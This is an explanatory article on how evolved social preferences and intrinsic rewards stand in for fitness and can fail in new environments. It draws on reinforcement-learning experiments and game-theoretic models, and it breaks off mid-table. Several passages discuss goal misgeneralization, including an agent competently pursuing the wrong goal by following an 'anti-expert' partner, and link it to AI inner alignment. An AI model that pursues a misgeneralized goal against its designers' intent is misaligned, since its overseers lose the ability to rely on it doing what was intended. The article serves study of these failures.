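# Evolved social preferences as stand-ins for fitness, and how they fail outside the environment that selected them

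## Fitness, reward and the environment of selection

An evolved social preference is an inner reward that depends on what happens to others, such as pleasure in helping or dislike of unequal shares. It spread through a population because individuals who had it left more descendants. Simulations can also produce social preferences, by copying the more successful of many artificial agents. In both cases the preference stands in for success at being copied. An animal can enjoy sharing food, for example, without any notion of descendants. This does no harm as long as animals that share also leave more descendants. When payoffs, group sizes or partners change, that may no longer be true, and the animal may go on sharing skilfully while its lineage shrinks.

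Researchers have studied this possibility in evolutionary biology, economics and reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

### Two timescales

*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) describes how selection gradually changes, over generations, an agent's reward function, the rule that turns experiences into pleasure or pain. Learning is faster. It adjusts the policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions to get that reward, within one lifetime. An animal can revise its policy many times before it dies, but in this picture it keeps the reward function it was born with.

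Experiments on curiosity suggest that selection can build in rewards this way. Hungry rats will sometimes explore unfamiliar space instead of eating, and monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, question an older theory that such activities become rewarding only because they have led to food or safety before. They point out that children explore very soon after birth, too early to have learned any such link. Exploration also keeps its appeal without fresh pairings with food, whereas a learned reward fades. They conclude that evolution probably made exploration pleasant because it contributed to reproductive success. They define the best reward function as the one that gives the learner the highest expected fitness.

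In AI research, an engineer usually supplies the reward function, as *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) notes. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) instead evolved rewards in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*. Each agent learned to play a game under a fixed inner reward, while selection acted more slowly on the inner rewards.

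Animals do not reliably learn to avoid a reward that no longer improves their fitness. Gannets that follow fishing boats get discarded fish for little effort, but the fish is unsuitable for their chicks. According to the review *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps*, the habit persists because the birds would have to learn to avoid something that feels like a good meal.

### Fitness and the kinds of reward

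Fitness is the quantity that determines which variants get copied. For organisms this is reproductive success, though a simple count of offspring can mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Fitness* sets out a standard philosophical definition of fitness as a propensity, by which one organism is fitter than another in a given environment if it will probably leave more offspring there. A fit animal can therefore still die childless through bad luck. Variation in offspring number from year to year also matters. A lineage that doubles every year grows sixteenfold in four years, while one that alternates between one and three offspring per parent grows only ninefold, although both average two. An average payoff is therefore a useful but imperfect measure of fitness.

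In a simulation, fitness is a score that the experimenter measures. Wang and colleagues measured an individual agent's fitness as a running average, over many episodes, of apples collected minus penalties.

Extrinsic reward is the payoff that the environment or the game gives an agent. Intrinsic reward is a reward that arises inside the agent, which learns to pursue it whether or not it raises fitness. In the model of Wang and colleagues the two simply add up:

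total reward = extrinsic reward + intrinsic reward

The line between intrinsic and extrinsic reward is partly a convention. Singh and colleagues observe that all of an animal's reward signals, including those for food, come from inside the animal, and they find no computational feature that firmly separates the two kinds. Rewarding behaviours differ in how directly they bear on reproductive success. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a narrower definition, which requires that an agent be able to compute its intrinsic reward from its own observations alone.

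Extrinsic reward and fitness also need separate names, even though many simulations compute fitness from extrinsic reward. In one version of the experiment by Wang and colleagues, five players shared an intrinsic reward function, and the function's fitness was the total extrinsic reward that all five earned. A player's own extrinsic reward could therefore fall while the fitness of its intrinsic reward function rose.

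A proxy is something an agent pursues that correlated with fitness where selection took place but is not itself fitness. Aquatic insects find water by flying toward polarized light, which for most of their history came from ponds. Solar panels polarize light more strongly than ponds do, and insects lay their eggs on them. ProSocial World's *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It* (2024), a tutorial for biologists, uses this case as its model because researchers have tested every step. They measured the light from the panels, offered insects a choice of surfaces, and then added white borders that made the panels 10 to 26 times less attractive.

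The selection environment consists of the payoffs, group sizes, partners and available actions under which a reward spread. The partners evolve too. Abrantes and colleagues call a reward aligned with evolution when maximizing it also maximizes the agent's fitness. They point out that some agents' behaviour affects the fitness of others, so a reward can drift out of alignment without any outside disturbance.

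### The social dilemma

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by defecting (acting selfishly), but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. The smallest case has two players with two actions each. In the payoff table, the first number in each cell is Player 1's payoff.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player 1 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

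Player 1 earns more by defecting whatever Player 2 does, getting 5 instead of 3 if Player 2 cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if Player 2 defects. The same holds for Player 2, so two self-interested players end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which gives players two motives for defecting. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) calls them greed, the gain from exploiting a cooperator (here 5 − 3 = 2), and fear, the loss a player avoids by not cooperating with a defector (here 1 − 0 = 1). Chicken involves only greed and Stag Hunt only fear, but some definitions, including the one in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026), count those games as social dilemmas too.

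The same principle applies to larger games. In Clean Up, a standard test for learning agents, players pick apples that grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river, and cleaning earns nothing. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives three conditions for a social dilemma that cover games of this size: the group's total reward rises when any one agent cooperates, each agent does better by defecting in at least some circumstances, and everyone prefers universal cooperation to universal defection.

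A social preference changes what the players are after. Fehr and Charness (2024), in *Social Preferences*, a review of the economic literature, define a person as having one if that person's utility depends on somebody else's material payoff as well as their own. Their simplest formula allows one weight for people who are behind and another for people who are ahead. With a single weight *w* it becomes:

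total reward = (1 − *w*) × own payoff + *w* × other's payoff

This equals the player's own payoff, which is the extrinsic reward, plus an intrinsic term, *w* × (other's payoff − own payoff). A negative *w* describes spite. With *w* = 0.5, a player facing a cooperator gets a total reward of 3 from cooperating and 2.5 from defecting. Facing a defector, the player gets 2.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. So this player cooperates with everybody, as does any player in this game with *w* above 0.4.

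### Reward misgeneralization and other failures

Suppose that during selection cooperators meet only cooperators, defectors meet only defectors, and agents are copied according to their payoffs. Agents with *w* = 0.5 earn 3 a round and selfish agents earn 1, so the social preference spreads. If one of the cooperative agents then moves into a population of defectors, it still cooperates even after correctly learning how its new partners behave, because cooperating brings 2.5 units of the reward it pursues and defecting brings only 1. Its payoff is 0 in every round, while defecting would earn it 1.

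Reward misgeneralization occurs when an agent still pursues its evolved reward competently, but in a new environment doing so no longer raises its fitness. The concept adapts an older one from AI research, goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that keep their abilities in unfamiliar conditions yet pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds the requirement that the agent also be capable of the intended goal in the new setting. For AI systems, "wrong" means different from what the designers intended, and inner alignment means agreement between a trained system's goal and its training objective. Evolution has no intentions, so the standard here is fitness. The added requirement still applies, because an agent that has no way to defect, or could not learn how, is not passing up a fitter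 course of action.

One of the examples in Shah and colleagues is social, although its agent learned from an engineered reward rather than an evolved one. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know, and in training it had an expert partner to follow. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it followed the new partner and kept losing points, although it could observe those losses. An agent acting at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

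Several other failures also lead to a low score. For example, an agent may never have learned to obtain its reward. Willis and colleagues mention "lazy" agents, which can appear when a whole team receives one common reward and no member can easily tell what its own actions contributed. A Clean Up player with an inner reward for the group's harvest might leave the river dirty for that reason. It would be doing badly on its own reward too, so its low payoff would not show that the reward had become harmful.

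Skills can also fail in a new setting. The sphere-visiting agent got stuck near the top of the map and did not follow any other agent when Shah and colleagues turned its view upside down.

Finally, the experimenter may have chosen a bad fitness measure from the start. Wang and colleagues counted the steps each agent spent cleaning to decide which agents should play together. If a designer who wanted helpful agents used that count as fitness, selection would favour agents that keep cleaning a river that is already clean and leave apples unpicked. This failure would occur even in the original environment. Organisms cannot fail in this way, because nobody chose their fitness measure.

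*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) cautions that failures of goal and failures of skill are often hard to tell apart, partly because a wrong goal may lead to incompetent behaviour. The difference still matters in practice. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans ahead using a model of its world. A more accurate model should reduce errors of skill, but if the reward guiding the agent's plans is wrong, better planning can make the outcome worse. The two kinds of failure are easier to distinguish in simulations with evolved rewards, because the researcher can read the reward function directly and check whether the agent is obtaining what the function specifies. With animals and people, the researcher has to infer the reward from behaviour.

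### What would count as evidence

Ecologists have faced a similar problem with habitats. An ecological trap is a habitat that animals choose at least as readily as better ones, although they do worse there. In *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence*, Robertson and Hutto (2006) required proof that animals preferred the habitat, or liked it as much as others, and that by a reasonable measure their fitness was lower there than in other habitats they could have used. Applying these criteria strictly to the published cases, Robertson and Hutto found only a few solid examples.

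For social rewards, a comparable demonstration has three parts:

1. Selection favoured the reward in environment A because pursuing it there raised fitness.
2. In environment B, the agent still pursues that reward and is good at obtaining it.
3. The agent's fitness in B is lower than an available alternative would give it in B.

Researchers can trace the history of a reward in a simulation by recording the run, but for living species they have to reconstruct it. ProSocial World asks for evidence that the trait existed in the ancestral environment. If the trait is claimed to have been an adaptation, it also asks for evidence that the trait promoted fitness there by a known mechanism. The tutorial's concept of evolutionary mismatch is broader than reward misgeneralization because it includes traits that were once neutral or harmful, and it counts damage to well-being as well as fitness.

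It is hard to show that an animal or person is pursuing the reward, because the same behaviour can have other causes. Robertson and Hutto do not assume that animals prefer a crowded habitat, since dominant animals may have driven the others there. Similarly, Fehr and Charness note that people may give because they expect repayment or care about their reputation, in which case they may have no social preference at all.

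Fitness has to be compared within B. A harsh environment lowers everyone's fitness, so a drop from A to B doesn't by itself show that the reward has failed. If every payoff in the table halves while cooperators still meet only cooperators, the cooperative agent drops from 3 to 1.5, but defectors get 0.5, so the cooperative agent's reward is still the better one to have. The comparison can be with another action open to the same agent, or with a different reward function that goes through the same learning in B. It also has to use a suitable measure of fitness, and money won in a laboratory game is at best a distant proxy for reproductive success.

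It is much easier to run selection separately in two environments and find that different rewards evolve, but this is a weaker result. It shows that selection depends on the environment, but it doesn't test what happens when an agent moves from one to the other. The agent may lose no fitness, because different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. In the table above, agents with *w* = 0 and *w* = 0.1 both defect against every partner and earn identical payoffs. To show a loss, a study has to take the agent that evolved in A, let it act and learn in B, and compare its fitness there with the fitness it could have had.

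## Why selection favours rewards that differ from fitness

Reward misgeneralization could not occur in an animal whose only pleasure was leaving descendants, because its reward and its fitness would coincide. If sharing food stopped increasing its number of descendants, it would have no reason to keep sharing. Researchers in reinforcement learning and economics argue that selection does not produce such animals because an agent with a short life and a poor understanding of its world usually leaves more descendants if it also enjoys other things.

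### The optimal-reward framework

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, judge a reward function by the fitness of the agents that learn from it, averaged over the environments they might be born into. The longer article that Singh and colleagues published the following year has a formula for the best one. In slightly simplified notation, it reads:

best reward function = argmax over *r* in *R* of 𝔼[*F*(*h*)], where *e* ~ *P* and *h* ~ ⟨*A*(*r*), *e*⟩

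- *A* is the agent without its reward function: its senses, its memory and its way of learning.
- *R* is the set of reward functions the agent could have, and *r* is one of them.
- *P* is a probability distribution over environments, and *e* ~ *P* means that chance picks the environment *e* according to *P*.
- ⟨*A*(*r*), *e*⟩ stands for agent *A* living in *e* and learning from *r*. The history *h* is everything that happens in one such life. Luck plays a part, so two lives in the same environment can differ.
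- *F*(*h*) is the fitness of that whole life, a single number.
- 𝔼 is the average over environments and lives, and "argmax" picks the *r* that makes this average largest.

*R* must include a fitness-based reward function, whose rewards over a lifetime add up to fitness. If fitness is the number of children, this function gives a reward of 1 at each birth and 0 at all other times. The best function in *R* therefore cannot do worse than the fitness-based one. It may do better, and according to Singh and colleagues, this possibility creates selection for rewards such as curiosity.

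The formula does not show whether mutation and selection would ever find the best function. It also takes a plain average over environments, which can mislead when a whole population goes through good and bad years together. Engineers use the same formula with a performance score in place of reproductive success. For instance, *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) formulates the search for a good reward function this way.

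### The hungry-thirsty experiment

Singh, Lewis and Barto tested the idea in a simulated world, a 6 × 6 grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. One corner holds food and another holds water. These corners are chosen at random at the start of each life and stay the same until it ends.

At each step the agent can move one square, eat or drink. It can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty. A meal prevents hunger for one step. After a drink, thirst has a 10% chance of returning at each later step. Fitness is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry, so drinking adds nothing to fitness directly, but an agent that never drinks soon becomes unable to eat.

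The agents learned by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the future reward each action will bring in each situation. A life lasted 75,000 steps. The reward could depend only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty, which makes four possible states. The researchers did not simulate evolution. They assigned each state a value between −1 and 1, which gave them 3,240 candidate reward functions, and tried every one in many sampled worlds. This function won:

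| State of the agent | Fitness gained | Winning reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent gains no fitness whether or not it is thirsty, but under the winning reward function, thirst lowers its reward by 0.04 a step. This penalty is small compared with the reward for eating, but the agent is hungry for most of its life, so it can learn from the difference at almost every step. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalized thirst in this way, and fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04. Some other functions kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time, but they rewarded this so heavily that the agent did not eat often enough.

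Even among rewards that track fitness exactly, the values chosen affected how well the agent did. A function that gave a positive reward for being fed and zero for being hungry did very poorly. One that gave a small negative reward for hunger did better, although both rank the outcomes identically. The researchers think the negative reward leads the agent to explore. The agent starts with estimates near zero for every action, so when hunger has a negative reward, the actions it has already tried soon look worse than the untried ones.

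Each successful agent had to learn its own route between food and water because the corners varied, but water was equally useful in every world, so its usefulness could be built into the reward. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, the abstract of a Simon Fraser University seminar, gives a similar reason why people care about food for its own sake. A long evolutionary history has established that food is good, but only the individual knows where it is.

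### Why fitness makes a poor teacher

Fitness is hard to learn from because it arrives late and rarely. In the hungry-thirsty world, an agent with a fitness-based reward gets nothing for its first drink. It must reach the food and eat before thirst returns, and it needs many repetitions to learn that drinking helped. Real reproduction is a far worse signal. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, cite an argument by the economist Arthur Robson about an animal that has to learn which foods are best where it lives. If it valued only descendants, it would have too small a sample to learn from, but if it enjoys certain nutrients, it can learn from every meal.

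Agents also have only a short life in which to learn. In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues replaced the food and water with two boxes. An agent had to open a closed box and eat on the very next step, before the food escaped. In one version, each life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half, so nothing an agent did could raise its fitness during that time. The best reward function penalised a hungry agent by 0.05 per step, but by only 0.01 while a box was half-open. Agents with this reward practised opening the empty boxes during the first half of their lives. When food appeared, they already knew where the boxes were and how to open them, while agents with a fitness-based reward had only begun to learn. Singh and colleagues add that a simple fitness-based reward would be enough for an agent with plenty of time, a stable world and a learning method certain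 to find the best policy.

The last of those conditions often fails too. In a third experiment, the agent moved around a grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one of them. Whenever the agent ate the worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The agent could see a worm only when standing on the same square, and it planned its moves with a model that ignored where the agent had already looked. The model kept predicting food in places where the agent had eaten before. The table gives the average number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

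| Reward | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only (fitness-based) | 1.09 |
| None (random behaviour) | 60.5 |
| Best found: eating, plus actions not tried recently | 408.7 |

With a reward equal to fitness, the agent usually got stuck and did far worse than one moving at random. The best reward function put a weight of 0.989 on doing something the agent had not done recently in that location and only 0.147 on eating. This kept the agent moving from one corridor to the next, which made up for its lack of memory.

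Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this explanation by letting the agent see the worm but varying how many steps ahead it could plan. With no planning, the agent behaved randomly and its reward made no difference. With eight steps or more, it could always foresee a path to the worm, and rewarding only eating produced the best possible behaviour. Between those extremes, adding a reward for novelty helped, in some cases as much as two more steps of planning. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limitations would never benefit from a reward that differed from its designer's goal.

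If that is right, a proxy compensates for a particular weakness. An agent with an inborn reward would keep pursuing the proxy even if it gained better means of planning and no longer needed the help.

### Valuing an action for its own sake

Samuelson and Swinkels reach a similar conclusion by a different route. Their agents do not learn over a lifetime. Each makes one decision, such as whether to eat a risky piece of food, and success means surviving long enough to reproduce. The probability of success is *p* if the agent accepts the food and *q* if it refuses. The agent sees an imperfect signal of each probability and applies the same rule to both signals to form its estimates. It gets a utility (the economists' term for what an agent tries to maximize) of 1 from success and an extra utility *y* from the act of accepting. It therefore accepts when:

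*y* + (estimated *p* − estimated *q*) > 0

An agent with *y* = 0 eats only because it believes eating will help it reproduce. One with a positive *y* also likes the food. Selection favours whichever *y* leads to success most often.

The main result is that, at the best *y*, the agent is indifferent exactly when its signals imply that accepting and refusing are equally good on average. So *y* = 0, which means caring about descendants alone, is best only if the two options really are equally good on average whenever the agent estimates that they are. An agent that understood perfectly how its world works would meet this condition, but any other agent would meet it only by coincidence.

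In one of their examples, *p* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent sees it exactly. The true value of *q* is always one third, but the agent's signal of *q* is pure noise, also spread evenly between 0 and 1. When the two options look equal to this agent, accepting is better by one sixth on average. The best *y* is one third, which raises the agent's rate of success from 50% to about 52.5%. An agent that knew *q* would succeed about 55.6% of the time, so liking the food recovers a little less than half of the success lost by not knowing *q*.

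Better knowledge would be a more complete remedy, but Samuelson and Swinkels think it is much harder to evolve. Small mutations can make an animal like carrots slightly more or less, and the most useful of these mutations will spread. Evolving an understanding of how vitamin A affects health would take trial and error over vastly more possibilities.

The strength of an evolved liking therefore need not match the importance of the thing liked. If an animal enjoys sex and knows that courtship leads to it, selection does not favour making courtship enjoyable as well. Evolved likings correct mistakes the agent would otherwise make, and the correction is largest where the agent's own information is least useful. People can decide not to blink, for example, but discomfort makes them blink within seconds.

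Samuelson and Swinkels compare the dangers of snakes and poisonous mushrooms. Suppose that a trip through an infested swamp carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fatal bite and otherwise does no harm, while a poisonous mushroom kills two people in a thousand and makes the rest ill. The mushroom is deadlier, but most people who eat it learn their mistake and stop. Someone who wrongly believes a swamp is safe gets no warning before the bite. Selection should therefore produce a fear of snakes that persists even when a person has good reason to think there are none. This persistence makes the fear useful, but it also means that people would still fear snakes in a country without them.

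Samuelson and Swinkels accept that some evolved urges are no longer useful, such as the urge to put on 20 pounds of fat before winter. They also warn against dismissing urges too readily, since a strong one may reflect real dangers that the individual has had no chance to learn about. Their mathematical argument, illustrated with familiar tastes and fears, explains why selection would favour valuing actions directly, but it does not show how any particular human taste evolved.

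### No guarantee outside the selection environment

The optimal-reward formula averages over environments, weighting each by its probability under *P*. An environment with zero probability therefore has no influence on which reward function is best, however badly learners with that function would do there. A rare environment has little influence, so the best function may do poorly in it as long as it does well enough in the common ones.

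For example, the winning reward function from the hungry-thirsty experiment gives twice as much reward for being fed while thirsty (1.0) as for being fed and not thirsty (0.5), although both contribute equally to fitness. This hardly matters in the original world, because a thirsty agent cannot eat. It gets the higher reward only when thirst happens to return during a meal, which it cannot cause.

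Suppose food and water lie in the same corner and a thirsty agent's attempts to eat succeed 60% of the time. An agent that drinks whenever it is thirsty would be fed on about 91% of steps and collect roughly 0.50 units of reward a step. One that never drinks would be fed on only 60% of steps but collect 0.58. A competent learner with the winning reward would stop drinking and lose about a third of the fitness it could have had. With a fitness-based reward, the same learner would collect more reward by drinking. The winning reward had this flaw in the original world too, but nothing there exposed it.

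A reward selected in one environment can also work in another. When Sorg and colleagues swapped the best reward functions for two related grid worlds, both still worked well. The framework does not guarantee that a reward will work or fail in a new environment. The result depends on which of the reward's features the change makes relevant.

The best reward also depends on the agent *A*. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues tested 5,196 reward functions in a modified hungry-thirsty task. They kept the environment the same and varied how quickly the agent learned, how much it valued later rewards, and which learning algorithm it used. The ranking of the reward functions under one learner was a poor guide to their ranking under another, and some functions that worked well for one learner worked badly for another. Much of this may be a failure of skill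 rather than reward misgeneralization, since a reward that suits one learning method can leave another unable to find a good policy. Even so, a change in the animal, as well as in its surroundings, can make a reward lose its value.

### When agents evolve together

The worlds described so far contain a single agent. Samuelson and Swinkels likewise assume that an agent's prospects do not depend on how common its type is. This assumption fails for social rewards. The cooperative agent from the earlier example earned 3 a round among cooperators and 0 among defectors, so the value of its reward depended on the rewards of the other agents.

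In the formula Abrantes and colleagues use, each agent's environment includes the policies of all the others. If those policies never change, the environment is fixed and a best reward function exists as before. If the other agents are also learning and evolving, each change in their behaviour can alter which reward is best for the first agent. Its lineage then adapts, which changes the environment of the others. Abrantes and colleagues see no clear fixed point at which this process would end.

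They avoid the problem in their own simulations by supplying a fixed reward from an outside source, which real animals don't have. This reward is tied to the survival and reproduction of an agent's genes, so it is always aligned with fitness, but a given learner might still achieve more with a different reward.

*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025) simulates how rewards evolve in both prey and predators. Up to 450 prey and 50 predators moved around a square enclosure. Each animal inherited four numbers from its parent, with mutations, which set how rewarding it was to eat, to move, to see prey and to see predators. Newborns had to learn how to act from scratch. The simulation had no fitness score. Animals that gained enough energy tended to reproduce, and those that ran out died.

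They ran the default version five times, for roughly 500 generations of prey each. Prey often evolved to find the sight of predators unpleasant, which amounts to fear. In two runs, however, most prey evolved to find predators attractive and to strongly like one another's company. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that safety in groups had made individual fear less necessary. In the same two runs, the predators' reward for seeing prey stayed near zero, perhaps because predators did not need to seek out prey that approached them.

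About halfway through one run, the population split into a lineage that relied mainly on grouping and another that kept apart and turned away from predators more sharply. The solitary lineage was smaller at first but later overtook the other. When Kanagawa and Doya gave the predators larger mouths, which made hunting easier, prey evolved both stronger fear and a stronger liking for company.

These results fit the idea of a moving target, but there were only five runs, and one lineage can overtake another partly by luck. The liking for company is also simpler than a social preference as defined here, since it depends on seeing other prey and not on how they fare. Kanagawa and Doya's simulation shows how partners and enemies shape a reward. It does not show how much fitness an animal loses when its partners and enemies change faster than its reward can, because evolved prey were never moved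 into a population with different habits.

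## Mathematical models of how concern for others evolves

In a mathematical model, a researcher can keep an evolved agent's preference fixed, change the habits of its partners and recalculate its fitness. Economists have built such models since the late 1980s and call the method the indirect evolutionary approach. In the survey *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, Alger (2023) traces the approach's beginnings to Robert Frank and to a 1992 paper by Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari.

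The models have two steps. First, agents play a game, and each picks the action that best serves its own preference, which may include concern for the other player. They reach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of actions in which neither player would prefer to switch given the other's action. Then selection copies agents according to their payoffs, regardless of how much they liked the outcome. The payoff is therefore both the extrinsic reward and the measure of fitness.

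Concern for others can survive this process if partners can see and react to each other's preferences, or if matching is assortative, so that cooperators meet each other more often than they would by chance. Otherwise, it should not survive, since an agent that cares only about its own payoff ought to collect at least as much.

### Preferences that partners can see

Alger's introductory example has two people fishing in one lake. A person who puts in effort *x* while the other puts in *y* gets:

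payoff = (10 − *y*/2) × *x* − *x*²

Two people who care only about their own payoffs each choose an effort of 4 and earn 16. A spiteful person wants to maximize their own payoff minus half of the other's. When a spiteful person is paired with a selfish one and each knows what the other wants, the spiteful person fishes harder, with an effort of about 4.52. The selfish person expects poorer fishing and cuts back to 3.87. The spiteful person earns about 16.02 and the selfish person 14.98. A few spiteful people in a selfish population therefore do slightly better than the rest and spread, although two spiteful people paired with each other earn only 14.8 each.

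Spite pays here because the partner backs off. In teamwork, where one person's effort makes the other's more productive, the partner of a visible altruist works harder in return, so altruism pays instead. Alger's formula covers both cases. Replace −*y*/2 in the payoff with *k* × *y*, where *k* lies between −1 and 1, and let agents maximize their own payoff plus *α* times the other's. The only stable weight is then:

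*α* = *k* / (2 − *k*)

For the lake, *k* is −0.5 and the stable weight is −0.2, a mild spite. For teamwork with *k* = 0.5, the stable weight is one third. Suppose an altruist with a weight of one third moves from the team to a lake where everybody else has the stable weight of −0.2. By the same equations, the altruist earns about 15.3, while a newcomer with the local preference would earn 15.6. The altruist's preference is now a disadvantage, but it lowers the payoff by only 2%.

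The losses can be larger in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Salahshour and Couzin (2025), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, let the weight *w* on the partner's payoff evolve in a population of 10,000 agents, all selfish at the start. The weight entered an agent's total reward as in the earlier formula, and each agent knew its partner's weight exactly. Write *R* for the payoff from mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection, *T* for defecting on a cooperator and *S* for cooperating with a defector. Two thresholds then determine what an agent does:

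- It prefers to cooperate with a cooperator if *w* is above (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *S*).
- It prefers to cooperate even with a defector if *w* is above (*P* − *S*)/(*T* − *S*).

With the payoffs used earlier (*R* = 3, *S* = 0, *T* = 5, *P* = 1), the threshold weight is 0.4 for cooperating with a cooperator and 0.2 for cooperating with a defector. Any agent that cooperates with cooperators therefore also cooperates with defectors, and in the simulations selfish agents took over. When *R* rises to 4.5, the first threshold drops to 0.1, and agents with weights between 0.1 and 0.2 return cooperation for cooperation and defection for defection. Cooperation evolved in the simulations once *R* exceeded 4, but it was not stable. Conditional cooperators sometimes failed to cooperate with one another, so unconditional cooperators did better and multiplied. Selfish agents then exploited the unconditional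 cooperators, and conditional cooperators recovered at the expense of the selfish agents.

Salahshour and Couzin also ran the model separately on Snowdrift (another name for Chicken) and Stag Hunt. Selection in Snowdrift favoured agents just altruistic enough to cooperate with everybody, which means a weight of about 0.5 when *T* = 5, *R* = 3, *S* = 1 and *P* = 0. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with thresholds of 0.4 and 0.2, such an agent would keep cooperating even with selfish partners and lose 1 a round, like the cooperative agent in the earlier example.

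### Hidden preferences and mimics

All of this depends on the partner's reaction. If the two people at the lake cannot see each other's preferences, a rare spiteful person still fishes harder, with an effort of 4.5, but the other has no reason to cut back from 4. The spiteful person then earns 15.75, less than the 16 that selfish people earn. Alger reports that, in general, selection favours agents who maximize their own payoff when preferences are hidden and matching is random. Altruists fail for the same reason. They give up some of their own payoff to help others, and partners who cannot recognize their altruism have no reason to treat them better than they treat selfish people.

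People's preferences are usually partly visible to others, who infer them from blushes, tightened lips and reputation. But the economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson have objected that such signals evolve too. An individual that looks kind but acts selfishly gets the benefits of appearing kind without making the sacrifices that kindness requires.

Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, built the objection into a model in which preferences evolve together with cunning. More cunning agents pay a fixed cost. When one of them meets a less cunning agent, it has some chance of deceiving it completely, which means that it sees the other's preference and can make the other believe anything about its own plans. If the deception fails, both see each other's preferences. Heller and Mohlin show that, in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a cooperative population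 is stable only if

gain from defecting on a cooperator < cost of extra cunning / chance of deceiving a simple cooperator

where the right-hand side refers to whichever level of cunning makes it smallest. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the gain is 2. If extra cunning costs 0.5 and deceives one simple cooperator in five, the ratio is 2.5 and cooperation holds. If it deceives every second one, the ratio is 1 and mimics can invade. Cooperation can therefore become unstable without any change in the game's payoffs, simply because lying has become easier.

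Uncooperative populations are also unstable in that case, because a mutant that cooperates with its own kind but defects against everyone else can invade them. This result relies on the generous assumption that equally cunning agents always see each other's preferences.

Whether preferences are hidden may also matter less in small populations. Huck and Oechssler (1998), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, proved that a preference for punishing unfair offers can evolve even when the players are anonymous. Heller and Mohlin connect this result with the population's finite size. When there are few competitors, an agent improves its relative position by making one of them poorer, even if it loses some payoff itself.

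### Assortative matching and *homo moralis*

Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, kept preferences hidden but gave up random matching. They measure assortment as a difference between two probabilities. For a population of cooperators and defectors it is:

assortment = chance that a cooperator meets a cooperator − chance that a defector meets a cooperator

Assortment is 0 when matching is random and 1 when each type meets only itself. Between siblings, it is 0.5 if each child copies its preference from one parent at random. This is because half the time, a sibling of a child with a rare preference copied the same parent, while children with the common preference almost never have a sibling with the rare one.

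Write *σ* for the assortment when one type is rare and π(*a*, *b*) for the payoff from playing *a* against *b*. Suppose that everybody plays *y* and a few newcomers play *x*. A newcomer meets another newcomer with probability *σ* and an established resident otherwise, so its average payoff is (1 − *σ*) × π(*x*, *y*) + *σ* × π(*x*, *x*). The residents are safe if no *x* brings newcomers more than the residents earn. An agent that chooses its own action by maximizing this same expression leaves a newcomer nothing better to do. Alger and Weibull call such agents *homo moralis* and write their utility, for any weight *κ* between 0 and 1, as:

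utility = (1 − *κ*) × π(*x*, *y*) + *κ* × π(*x*, *x*)

Here *x* is the agent's own action and *y* its partner's. The first term is the agent's actual payoff. The second is the payoff it would get if its partner also chose *x*, an idea that resembles Kant's rule of acting only as one could want everybody to act. The weight *κ* is the degree of morality. Alger and Weibull's main result is that the stable degree of morality equals the degree of assortment, *σ*. Mutants that behave differently cannot invade a population with *κ* = *σ*. Under some technical conditions, a population that behaves differently from one with *κ* = *σ* can be invaded.

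Strictly speaking, *homo moralis* has no social preference, because the second term of its utility function is the payoff it would get if its partner acted as it does, not its partner's actual payoff. It can still give up some of its own payoff to help others. In a simple game, cooperating lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, whatever the partner does. If both acted alike, cooperating would raise the agent's payoff from 0 to 2. The agent therefore cooperates if −(1 − *κ*) + 2*κ* is positive, that is, if *κ* exceeds 1/3.

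When assortment is 0.5, selection favours a *κ* of 0.5, so the agents cooperate. The table compares these agents with defectors when each type makes up half of the population, first in their original environment and then under random matching.

| | Assortment 0.5 | Random matching |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator's chance of meeting a cooperator | 75% | 50% |
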